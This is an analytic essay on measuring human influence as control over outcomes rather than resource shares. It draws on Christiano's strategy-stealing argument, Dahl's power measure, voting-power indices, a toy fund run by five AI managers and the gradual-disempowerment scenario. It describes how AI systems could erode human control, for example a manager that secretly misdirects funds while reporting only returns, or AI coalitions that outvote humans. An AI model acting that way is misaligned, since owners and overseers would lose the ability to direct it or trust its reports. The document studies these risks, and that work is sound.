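# Measuring human influence by control over outcomes instead of resource holdings

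## Two ways to ask how much influence humans have

As companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems, researchers have begun to ask how much influence humans still have over events, and how to tell if it is shrinking. One way to answer is to count what humans own, such as their share of the wealth, land, computing power or votes. The other is to work out how differently events would have gone if humans had chosen differently. The two answers usually match, since people who own a lot can usually get a lot done. They can differ when something else, such as an AI system, stands between the owner and the result.

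There are hardly any agreed ways to measure the second kind of influence yet. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that there is no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human decision-making. They worry about a threshold, suggested by several theories, beyond which people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to reverse the erosion. A measure that changes only after the loss has happened would then be of little use. Their own metrics track which groups of people and AI systems can settle a decision, and do not include ownership.

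Resource shares are still the natural place to start, because there is a serious argument that they are enough.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), makes the argument. Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of the humans around it, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The AI might be much better than humans at turning resources into more resources, in which case its share would grow. Christiano answers that humans can do whatever the AI does. They can split into 99 groups, each with about as many resources as the AI, and each group can gather influence as effectively as the AI. By symmetry, no group should expect to end up with less influence than the AI, so humans together should keep about 99% of it.

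Christiano takes the symmetry step from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, every player submits an action, and a fixed rule that treats all players alike then divides one unit of "shares" among them. If the majority knows the minority's strategy, it can form as many groups of the minority's size as its numbers allow and have each group play that strategy independently. Call the minority's expected share x. If the majority outnumbers the minority 99 to 1, it can form 99 groups, and each also expects x. The total cannot exceed one unit, so 100x ≤ 1. The minority therefore expects at most 1/100, and the majority expects at least 99/100.

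For slimmer majorities, the guarantee is weaker than the headline suggests. If 60% of the players face the other 40%, the majority can form only one copy of the minority, which leaves a fifth of all players with nobody to imitate. Then 2x ≤ 1, so the 60% side is guaranteed only half. A commenter on Taylor's post showed that in some games the majority can do no better.

It is also unclear what copying means. The model treats an action as the same whoever takes it, but in real life whether an action is good depends on the agent's circumstances. Taylor concludes that agents would need to copy a method for turning their own circumstances into a plan for gaining resources, and she admits that it is not obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour.

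Christiano combines these ideas in what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a counterpart plan that would win them about as much "flexible influence". The name comes from game theory. Christiano explains in the comments that he imagines the humans' AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find its strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

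*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on a personal blog, illustrates the argument with a hedge fund. The fund has a million dollars and mistakenly gives $100,000 to a competitor, then splits the rest into nine funds of $100,000 that copy the competitor's strategy. The plan fails if the nine funds can't find out what the competitor is doing or lack the engineers to copy it.

Christiano says his assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason with. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and he worries most that people will learn to build smart AI without learning to build AI that shares their aims. Several of the eleven matter here because humans lose influence without first losing any property. People care about many things besides the distant future. If an AI with 1% of resources uses all of them to shape that future and humans use a tenth of their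 99%, the AI's 1% competes with 9.9%, and it ends up with around a tenth of the influence. Some influence also doesn't depend on resources. Christiano's example is a parliament with obscure procedures, where a clever manoeuvre favours one set of values and the other side has no equivalent manoeuvre to copy.

### What "flexible" adds

Christiano calls influence "flexible" when humans can decide later what to do with it. He includes this condition because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose only goal is paperclips can commit itself today, but an AI that works for people has to keep their options open. In a comment, he says one natural strategy for such an AI is to get into a good position to influence the world and "then ask the user later".

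Suppose the humans later decide what they want, but the same things get built whatever they decide. They would still own 99% of everything, but they would have no flexible influence in Christiano's sense. His argument depends on the later decision making a difference, and the resource share is a good proxy for that only if whoever manages the resources will ask the owners what they want and then do it. Christiano does not put the point this way, and he has less need to, since he treats alignment as a separate problem that has to go well before the rest of the argument can work.

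The same blog essay contains an example. Account statements from an ordinary investment fund and a Ponzi scheme can look exactly alike until you ask for your money back, which only the ordinary fund returns.

### Holdings and counterfactual control

An actor's *holdings* are what the actor owns or has a formal right to, such as wealth, land, computing power or votes. An actor's *counterfactual control* is how much outcomes would differ if the actor chose differently.

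Resource holdings and control can exist separately. An investor in a Ponzi scheme has holdings on paper but no control over the money. A civil servant who decides which bridges a ministry builds has considerable control but owns none of the budget.

Resource holdings have practical advantages as a measure. Registers and accounts already record them, they come in units that add up, and people who disagree about politics can still agree on who owns a building. Counterfactual control has none of these advantages, and estimating it requires a disputable model of how everyone else would have responded to a choice that was never made. The argument for measuring control anyway is that it is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether humans are still in charge.

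### Some vocabulary

The formal measures share a small set of terms. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines them for one human and one robot. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. An *action* is something an agent can do in that state. The human's and robot's actions together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part. The resulting sequence of states is a *trajectory*.

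A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Policies are the useful concept for questions about control because they cover situations that never come up. A manager's policy, for example, includes what it would have done with instructions nobody sent, which a record of how it handled Monday's one instruction would leave out.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project that returns 10 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3 has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, although it will never return exactly that.

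A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two such questions, or two bits, and identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives less information on average when the odds are uneven. If one answer has a 90% chance, learning the answer gives you about 0.47 bits on average, because you would usually have guessed it.

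### Four things to settle first

The question "How much would outcomes differ if humans chose differently?" has no answer until someone specifies whose choice varies, what stays constant, which outcomes count, and over what period.

A measure of human influence depends on whether it varies one person's choice or a whole group's. A single voter almost never changes the result of a national election, although the electorate as a whole decides it. Humans can therefore have full control as a group even when each person has almost none. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, compute a figure for each person separately, averaging other people's behaviour over the goals they might have, and then combine the figures. Moon and Boudreaux work with groups throughout.

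A measure of influence must also specify what counts as choosing differently, which could mean pressing a different button or pursuing a different aim. A control panel that nobody understands scores well if we vary the button, but badly if we vary the aim, because people don't know which button would achieve it. Heitzig and Potham vary the aim, using a model of how a person with that aim would behave, including their mistakes. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), describes the target as roughly how many goals a person can freely choose to reach, given their information, their cognitive capabilities and what others do.

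How much control you seem to have over an agent depends on what you hold constant about it. Suppose you tell a manager to fund project 3 and it does. If you hold its *action* constant, project 3 gets the money whatever you say, so you appear to have no control even though the manager obeys you perfectly. Your control shows up if you hold its *policy* constant, because a different instruction then leads to a different project. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues choose to hold the robot's policy constant, which is plainly the better choice here. Over longer periods, though, people and AI systems adapt to one another, so even policies may change. Heitzig and Potham let the humans in their model react to the robot's past actions, but not to its policy, which the humans cannot see.

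A measure of control over outcomes must specify which outcomes count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is. A measure that counts every physical difference will therefore include a great deal of control that people don't care about. Counting only a list of goals avoids this, but someone has to choose the goals, and the results depend on that choice. Heitzig and Potham respond by having the AI consider a very wide range of goals a person might come to have, because they doubt that it can reliably learn the goals people have now.

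How much influence humans have depends on the period considered. Someone who can switch off a system may have complete control today but much less in ten years if hospitals depend on the system by then. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a window with a fixed number of steps. Heitzig and Potham instead use a discount factor, a number below one that multiplies the value of reaching a goal for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a goal that you are certain to reach in ten steps counts for about 0.35 as much as one reached now. Christiano's argument is about the very long run, so a person could accept it and still think that humans are losing control this decade.

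### One fund, five managers

A small example allows the measures to be compared. A human owns 90 of the 100 units in an investment fund, and whoever owns the other ten sends no instructions. The fund can finance one of four projects. The human wants exactly one of them and sends the AI manager an instruction naming it. The manager then funds one project, and the example ends there. Calculations that require the probability that the human wants a given project use one in four for each.

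The basic question for this fund is which project would have received the money if the human had sent a different instruction, with the manager's policy held constant, over a single round. Five managers give five patterns of answer:

| Manager | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 | Instruction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 |
| Fixed | Project 1 | Project 1 | Project 1 | Project 1 |
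| Noisy | Project 1 with probability 0.7, each other project 0.1 | Project 2 with probability 0.7, each other project 0.1 | Project 3 with probability 0.7, each other project 0.1 | Project 4 with probability 0.7, each other project 0.1 |
| Scrambled | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 | Project 1 |
| Anticipating | The project the human wants | The project the human wants | The project the human wants | The project the human wants |

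The scrambled manager funds the project listed after the one the owner asks for, or the first project if the owner asks for the fourth. The example adapts a construction by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in which an interface responds to the pursuit of one goal by delivering what pursuing another would have brought. It depends on the owner not knowing about the shift, because an owner who knew could ask for the project before the one they wanted.

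The anticipating manager ignores the instruction. It has correctly worked out which project the human wants, and it funds that one. Sending a different number, even a random one, would not have changed where the money went, but wanting a different project would have. How much influence the human has in this case therefore depends on whether one varies the instruction or the want behind it.

The human's holdings are 90% under all five managers, so you couldn't tell the managers apart from a register of ownership. You might not be able to tell them apart from a record of results either. Suppose the human wants project 1, asks for it, and gets it. The records for the obedient manager and the fixed manager would then be identical. The two differ only in what they would have done if the human had sent one of the other three instructions.

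## Owning resources and having power

The human in the fund example owns 90 units whichever manager runs the fund, but has a say over where the money goes under only some managers. Political scientists and philosophers studied how owning things differs from being able to do things long before anyone worried about AI managers. Many of them treat power as an ability and resources as one of its causes.

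The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight. Dahl concludes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

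Dahl calls the resources a person can draw on the *base* of their power. When a US president deals with a senator, the base includes the jobs the president can hand out, his right to veto bills and his charm. The base is "inert, passive" until he uses it, for example by threatening a veto. Even then, the threat may not change what the senator does.

### Two mistakes about power

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss names two mistakes people make when they look for power. One, the *vehicle fallacy*, equates power with the things that produce it. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is an ingredient, not the ability itself. The owner's 90 units similarly help explain what the owner can do, but you can't find out what that is by counting them.

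The *exercise fallacy* equates power with its use. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2025) gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill had that power even if he refused to use it, and he could not get rid of it without a change in the law.

This mistake is easy to make about AI because delegating a decision looks a lot like losing control of it. Someone who lets an AI manager run their investments for a year may send it no instructions. Measuring their influence by counting instructions would then give zero, even though they might still be able to step in at any moment.

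Morriss also distinguishes *ability*, what someone could do in suitable conditions, from *ableness*, what they can do in their actual conditions. A person who knows how to drive but has no car has the ability to drive to work but not the ableness. Questions about how much influence humans have are mostly about ableness, since people who know how to run the economy have little influence over it if machines prevent them from running it.

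### Dahl's measure

Dahl also puts a number on power. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts in a certain way, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act that way. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Dahl's student Jones will read a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If Dahl only asks politely, the chance stays at 1% and M is zero. In another of his examples, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he doesn't, so M is 0.3. M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would otherwise stay at home on Saturday, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

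In principle, M avoids both of the mistakes Morriss identified. It depends on how B responds, not on what A owns, and it compares two hypothetical cases, so A can have power without ever using it.

We can apply M to the fund using project 3 as an example. Let p₁ be the probability that project 3 gets the money if the owner asks for project 3, and p₂ the probability that it gets the money if the owner asks for one of the other three projects, each equally likely.

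| Manager | Human holdings | p₁ | p₂ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 90% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Scrambled | 90% | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Anticipating | 90% | 1 if the owner wants project 3, otherwise 0 | The same as p₁ | 0 |

The scrambled manager produces a negative number because asking for project 3 guarantees that it gets nothing, while asking for project 2 would have funded project 3. An owner who knew this could ask for project 2, and M for that act is 1. M therefore depends on which act we examine, and the owner may not know which act would fund project 3.

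In *Toward a Theory of Social Power*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972) wanted a framework precise enough for questions such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country. Roughly, in his account, a person has power over an issue if they would get one outcome if they wanted it, and the other if they wanted that instead. Both conditions are necessary. An owner who wants project 1 gets it from the fixed manager, but would still get project 1 if they preferred project 3, so they have no power over where the money goes.

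When the manager anticipates what the owner wants, the result follows the owner's wants, although nothing the owner does brings it about. Goldman would probably not call this power, since Abizadeh lists him among the theorists who think power must work through its holder's actions.

### The case for counting resources

M is hard to calculate because the two probabilities are hard to find. Dahl and two colleagues tried to estimate them for 34 US senators who served from 1946 to 1954. They needed to know how likely a bill was to pass if a given senator worked for it and if the senator did nothing. Nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before a vote, so the researchers used each senator's own vote as a stand-in. This led to what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator who does nothing beforehand, guesses which side will win and votes with it will seem to have enormous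 influence, because the Senate's decision will nearly always match his vote.

Even with good estimates, it is hard to say who has more power overall. Dahl can almost always get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam. The New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl sees no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale, so any answer about whether he or the police have more power would be arbitrary. The same problem arises in the Senate results, where Senator Green ranked near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on taxes.

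Counting resources avoids these problems because it requires no model of what would have happened and the shares add up to 100%. If the human share of the fund falls from 90% to 80%, other owners must have gained ten points. A researcher can look up who they are and repeat the count every year.

The political scientist Keith Dowding has defended a resource-based account of power for decades. Two of his critics, the sociologists Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund, describe it in *Power and Luck* (2005). Dowding separates *outcome power*, the ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes, from *social power*, the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives for the same purpose. In his view, people have social power because of the resources they bring to a bargain, which include legal authority, information and reputation as well as money.

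His definition of power helps explain why he looks at resources instead of results. He defines it as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across the possible worlds that differ from the real one only in what other people want. Whether you get what you want today depends partly on who agrees with you, but you would keep your resources even if everyone disagreed.

Dowding, following the political theorist Brian Barry, uses *luck* to mean getting what you want without trying. He thinks capitalists are often "systematically lucky", because elected governments have their own reasons to avoid policies that would hurt business. To tell luck from power, he would look at what happens when somebody challenges capitalists' interests, because capitalists who are only lucky will have no way to respond.

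Lukes and Haglund object that governments are careful with business because of what businesses can do to them through ordinary investment decisions, lobbying and the media. Barry also attacked the resource account. Dowding replied in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003) that his own definitions produce fewer anomalies and give empirical research a better foundation. Barry responded in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) that capitalists collectively have power over governments, just as consumers collectively have power over producers, and that only an arbitrarily narrow concept of power could hide this.

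The critics have the stronger argument about business, since a government that expects investors to leave is responding to something investors can do. But the distinction is still useful for thinking about AI, because people whose AI systems happen to share their aims could get everything they want for years and then be powerless once the aims diverge.

Dowding also argues, in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), that counting resources does not commit the vehicle fallacy if we measure them in relation to what other people have. A million dollars gives someone much more power in a poor town than in a bidding war between billionaires. This is a good reason to measure shares of resources instead of amounts.

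However, he concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. If so, measuring a resource properly means working out how other people would respond to its use. The resource account then requires some of the modelling that simply counting resources was supposed to avoid.

### From a share of resources to a share of influence

Someone who uses the human share of resources as a measure of human influence is relying on an argument with four premises:

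1. Resources buy effects at the same rate for every owner.
2. The owner's choice, and not the manager's, settles how the resources are used.
3. Owners can tell what they are getting.
4. Nobody can block them.

If all four are true, people who own 90 of the 100 units should have about 90% of the influence, assuming that influence can be divided into shares at all.

Measuring influence by share of resources assumes that each unit achieves the same amount whoever owns it. Suppose humans own 90 units and an AI owns 10, but each AI unit achieves three times as much as a human unit. The human units then produce 90 units of effect and the AI's produce 30, so the human share of the total is 75%. If each AI unit achieves nine times as much, the human share is half.

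There are reasons to expect some difference of this kind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms can copy AI workers for the cost of the computing power, run them without rest, and avoid most of the regulation that comes with employing people. Rates already differ between human groups. Lukes and Haglund argue that business lobbies have disproportionate power in the US Congress over policies that affect business, and use their access to members to sidetrack social movements.

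The best reply is that humans can use the same AI. If an AI manager triples what a unit can achieve, the humans can hire one for their 90 units. This is close to Christiano's point about copying an opponent's strategy. Hiring an AI manager works if the AI is for sale and its advantage comes from skill. It works less well for lobbying, where a newcomer can't buy twenty years of contacts. It also requires humans to hand their property to AI managers, so it succeeds only if those managers do what the owners choose.

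A researcher who judges influence by job title can pick the wrong person. Dahl describes a company president who announces new policies and whose top officials immediately comply. An investigation then finds that the head of the sales department had suggested every one of these policies to him.

AI systems could end up in the position of the sales head. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies toward this, because AI systems may eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would then lose business to those that don't.

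Owners can answer that they give nothing up by delegating. Shareholders have long employed managers who know more than they do, and they protect themselves with audits, boards and the right to dismiss. Treating every delegated decision as lost power would be the exercise fallacy.

This is a good answer as long as dismissing the manager would change something. If every manager for hire would fund project 1, the owner can replace the fixed manager as often as they like and project 1 will still get the money. Dismissal can also be too damaging to use. If the only obedient manager is so bad at the job that the fund would collapse within a year, the owner can take back control only briefly.

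To correct a manager's mistake, owners need to be able to tell which project their money funded. Suppose the scrambled manager reports only a yearly return, not the project it funded. An owner who asked for project 3 has no reason to change the instruction, and unknowingly keeps funding project 4. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI labour will be too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee, and that people may need more AI to review it.

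In politics, people already sometimes misjudge what they are getting. Lukes and Haglund quote the writer Thomas Frank on the campaign to repeal the US estate tax. Republicans often presented repeal as a way to help small farmers, but farms were only a tiny percentage of the assets the tax covered. The very rich stood to gain by far the most, so anyone who supported repeal for the farmers' sake was mostly helping the very rich.

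But people control many things they don't understand. Kulveit and colleagues describe how many farmers, scientists, logistics workers and baristas make it possible to buy a coffee. The buyer doesn't need to know how any of that works to notice that the coffee is bad and go elsewhere. Judging a result usually takes much less knowledge than judging the method behind it. This protects owners only when they can judge the result in time to act on it. People with money in a pension fund, for example, may not find out for thirty years whether it has done its job.

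Owning a resource may not give a person control over an outcome, because others can block them. A person can own a field outright and still be unable to build a house on it without planning permission. Opponents can also block people by wearing them down. Lukes and Haglund describe how US employers can prolong a dispute with workers who try to form a union until the workers run out of resources, and how these employers risk only mild penalties for breaking the law.

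The side with more money won in these cases, which a defender of resource shares would count as support for the measure. Humans with 90% of everything could plausibly afford the best lawyers and lose few disputes if they acted together, but they are billions of separate owners.

Dowding emphasises that a group can fail to get what it wants even when nobody opposes it, because its members can't organise. His later paper *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* again links powerlessness to such collective action problems. Billions of people who share ninety units of resources could therefore achieve less than a few AI systems that hold ten units and coordinate easily.

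### How ownership could outlast influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future, which they call *gradual disempowerment*, in which several of these premises fail together. Humans lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another, without a sudden takeover. People currently steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it is at least as important that institutions can't function without people.

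In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Both therefore have practical reasons to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content, and those reasons weaken as AI takes over the work.

People could keep legal ownership through much of this. In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but people still live well on income from capital, government redistribution or a basic income. The economy grows quickly and looks healthy by the usual statistics. Meanwhile, AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all activity might serve AI operations unrelated to what people want.

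Government could change in the same way. People would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. If AI also ran the police and army, the government would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders. Citizens could then hold legal title to most of the country and still be able to do very little if the government stopped respecting that title.

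In this scenario, humans may lose some ownership as well as influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to command a growing share of economic resources, and they mention that some systems may effectively own themselves. A count of holdings could detect that change, but it would miss cases where humans keep their property and AI managers decide what to do with it.

The paper suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much these systems spend without supervision. These figures would help, but they would not distinguish the anticipating manager, which funds what the owner wants, from the fixed one, which does not, because an AI makes the decision in both cases.

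The evidence for gradual disempowerment consists of arguments about incentives and comparisons with history. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

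Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, weakening the institutions people would need to push back. Jedlička says his historical analogies are mainly heuristic, and they don't establish that resistance would work. But if he is right that resistance would at least be serious, holdings deserve more weight than the gradual disempowerment story gives them, because people who still have property and votes can use them to resist.

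### Control without ownership

People can also have influence over things they don't own. The policeman at Dahl's intersection directs cars that aren't his, and a regulator can veto a project without having money in it.

Suppose the fund also has such a regulator. She owns no units, but the manager needs her approval for every project, and if she refuses, the money stays in the bank. When the obedient manager is in charge and the owner asks for project 3, the project gets the money with probability 1 if the regulator approves and probability 0 if she refuses. Her M over project 3 is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, even though her holdings are 0%.

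If the owner asks for a different project, project 3 gets nothing no matter what she does, so her M over it is 0. With the four instructions equally likely, her average M over project 3 is 0.25. The owner's power now depends on her as well. If she would always refuse project 3, the owner's M over it falls from 1 to 0, while the owner's holdings stay at 90%.

The regulator can stop any project but can't start one. She may still influence the choice by bargaining, for example by telling the owner that she will approve only project 2. Dahl makes the same point about presidents, who can change a bill by threatening to veto it.

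A defender of holdings can reply that a veto is a formal right and should be listed as a resource next to the 90 units. This fits Dowding's broad idea of resources, which might also be used to repair the argument from resource shares by counting legal authority, information and the ability to organise. But nobody knows how many units a veto is worth. To find out, we would have to ask what the owner and the manager would have done without it, which is the kind of question that counting resources was meant to avoid. Money, vetoes and information also have no common unit in which they could add up to 100%.

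Some influence doesn't correspond to any extra right. The judges on a state supreme court have one vote each, but Dowding mentions studies of US state courts in which decisions went with the first voters more often when judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order. The head of sales in Dahl's company has even less formal power, since he has no right to set company policy. A researcher would discover his influence only by noticing that he had proposed each policy before the president announced it.

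## Voting weight and decisiveness

Voting is the one case where we can calculate both holdings and control exactly. A member's holding is the number of votes they have, which anyone can look up. To find the member's control, we can list every way the others could vote and check when this member's votes would change the result.

A member has a *swing*, or decisive vote, if a proposal would pass with their yes and fail with their no, given how everyone else votes. A member who never has a swing is a *null player*, however many votes they have.

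### Luxembourg's one vote

The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had six member countries when it began in 1958. Their ministers met in a Council, where Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, usually needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Mayer, 2018) examines the textbook claim that Luxembourg's vote in this Council could never make a difference.

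The claim is easy to check. From Germany's point of view, the other five countries can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Germany has a swing when their yes votes add up to between 8 and 11, since its own four votes then bring the total to at least 12. There are ten such cases:

- France and Italy both vote yes, but the Netherlands and Belgium do not both join them (six cases).
- Either France or Italy votes yes, and both the Netherlands and Belgium join in (four cases).

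The Netherlands is decisive when the other countries' yes votes total 10 or 11. This happens when exactly two large countries and Belgium vote yes, whatever Luxembourg does, which makes six cases. Luxembourg would be decisive only if the others' yes votes totaled exactly 11, which is impossible because each of the other countries has an even number of votes.

The *Penrose–Banzhaf index* is a member's number of swings divided by the number of ways the others can vote. If every other member decides by tossing a fair coin, the index equals Dahl's M, which is how much a person's act changes the probability of an outcome. In that case, a proposal passes with probability 12/32 if Germany votes yes and 2/32 if it votes no, so Germany's index is the difference, 10/32.

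The *Shapley–Shubik index* considers every order in which the six countries could join the yes side one at a time. A country's index is the share of these 720 orders in which the total first reaches 12 or more when that country joins. These shares always add up to 100%, whereas Penrose–Banzhaf values usually don't.

| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Swings (out of 32) | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
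|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 0.3125 | 0.233 |
| Netherlands, Belgium (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 0.1875 | 0.150 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg therefore had 5.9% of the votes and no control under this rule. But Mayer shows that the textbooks leave out the Council's other rules. When the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, a decision needed 12 votes and the support of four countries. If only the three large countries were in favour, Luxembourg could be the fourth, which gave it one swing. Until the end of 1965, every country also had a veto, which gave Luxembourg a great deal of control.

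### A shareholder with 49%

Suppose a company has two shareholders, one with 49% of the votes and one with 51%, and a motion needs more than half to pass. Voting theorists call the 51% shareholder a *dictator* because that shareholder decides every motion alone. The 49% shareholder has no swings, meaning that their vote never changes the outcome.

If 51 people with 1% each replace the larger shareholder, the 49% shareholder has almost complete control. Their vote decides the outcome whenever between 2 and 50 of the small shareholders vote yes. The Shapley–Shubik index gives equal probability to every number of yes votes from 0 to 51, so their score is 49/52, or about 94%. The Penrose–Banzhaf index gives equal probability to every combination of votes, and very few combinations are nearly unanimous, so their score is practically 1.

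A share register would show a 49% holding in both companies. The difference in control comes from how the other shares are divided, and the small shareholders could reverse it by agreeing to vote together.

### The five managers

In the fund example, the human has 90 of the 100 units. If the owners voted on which instruction to send, with one vote per unit, the human would be a dictator. The human's voting index for the instruction is therefore 1 under all five managers, so we learn no more about the managers from it than from the register.

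We can fix this by treating the manager as part of the voting rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly proposes modelling deployed AI systems as *social choice functions*, rules that turn people's preferences into collective decisions. For the fund, we can ask how often a different instruction would have changed which project got the money.

| Manager | Human holdings | Decisive over the instruction | Decisive over the project |
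|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy | 90% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Scrambled | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Anticipating | 90% | 1 | 0 |

The figure for the noisy manager applies if the manager follows the instruction 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four projects at random. It then funds the project the owner asked for with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, as in the original example.

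The scrambled manager gets the highest possible score because any change in the owner's instruction changes the project, although never to the one the owner names. Voting theory normally excludes such cases by assuming that an extra yes vote can't make a winning proposal lose. That assumption is reasonable for a show of hands, but it may not hold when an AI system turns the votes into a result.

### Do the indices describe real voters?

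One objection to both indices is that people don't vote at random. On a board of five that decides by majority, a member is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 combinations of their votes, so the member's Penrose–Banzhaf index is 0.375. But if each of the other four independently approves 90% of proposals, the probability that the member is decisive is only 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.05.

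Voters also influence each other. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had close economic ties before 1958 and often took common positions. Mayer models them as a bloc that first decides by a majority of the three countries and then casts all five votes together. In this model, Luxembourg has six swings, as many as the Netherlands. If Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg support a proposal and Luxembourg changes its mind, Belgium is outvoted inside the bloc and the proposal loses all five votes.

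Defenders of the indices reply that the indices measure the voting rules, not the voters. Countries choose a voting system before they know which proposals will come up or who their allies will be, so they need a way to compare systems that doesn't depend on current alliances. Treating all combinations alike keeps those alliances out of the comparison.

This is a good defence if the question is whether a constitution is fair. Some results don't depend on the assumption. Luxembourg's zero under the 12-vote rule holds for any probabilities, as long as its vote does not affect how others vote, because no combination of the other members' votes gives it a swing.

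The defence is weaker if we want to measure how much control people have now. If we know that two AI members of a board run on the same model and will nearly always agree, it makes little sense to calculate human influence as if those two members voted independently.

### Coalitions of people and AI systems

Moon and Boudreaux use *social choice theory*, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, to describe how AI could reduce human control. Their model is built around the theory's idea of a *decisive coalition*, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

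One proposal is to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. Under the Council's 12-vote rule, for example, there were four minimal winning coalitions: the three large countries together, and each pair of large countries with the Netherlands and Belgium. Luxembourg belonged to none of them.

The model has three pathways by which humans lose control:

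- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer humans take part in decisions. If a company automates two seats out of a five-person board and leaves three, two people can now form a majority instead of three.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power and so become members of decisive coalitions.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems influence which options reach the humans who decide.

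In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux emphasises that each handover of a decision to an AI can be sensible, since it may save time and improve the result, but after thousands of them humans may no longer be deciding anything. He therefore thinks trends matter more than any single measurement.

### A board with five seats

A five-seat board that decides by majority has ten minimal winning coalitions, one for each way to choose three members from five.

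If two of the members are AI systems and three are human, three of the ten coalitions contain both AIs and one human, six contain one AI and two humans, and one is entirely human. The three humans can still pass or block anything if they vote together, even though nine of the ten coalitions include an AI.

If an AI takes a third seat, all ten coalitions include an AI. The two remaining humans can no longer pass or block anything without help, and the three AIs can do both on their own.

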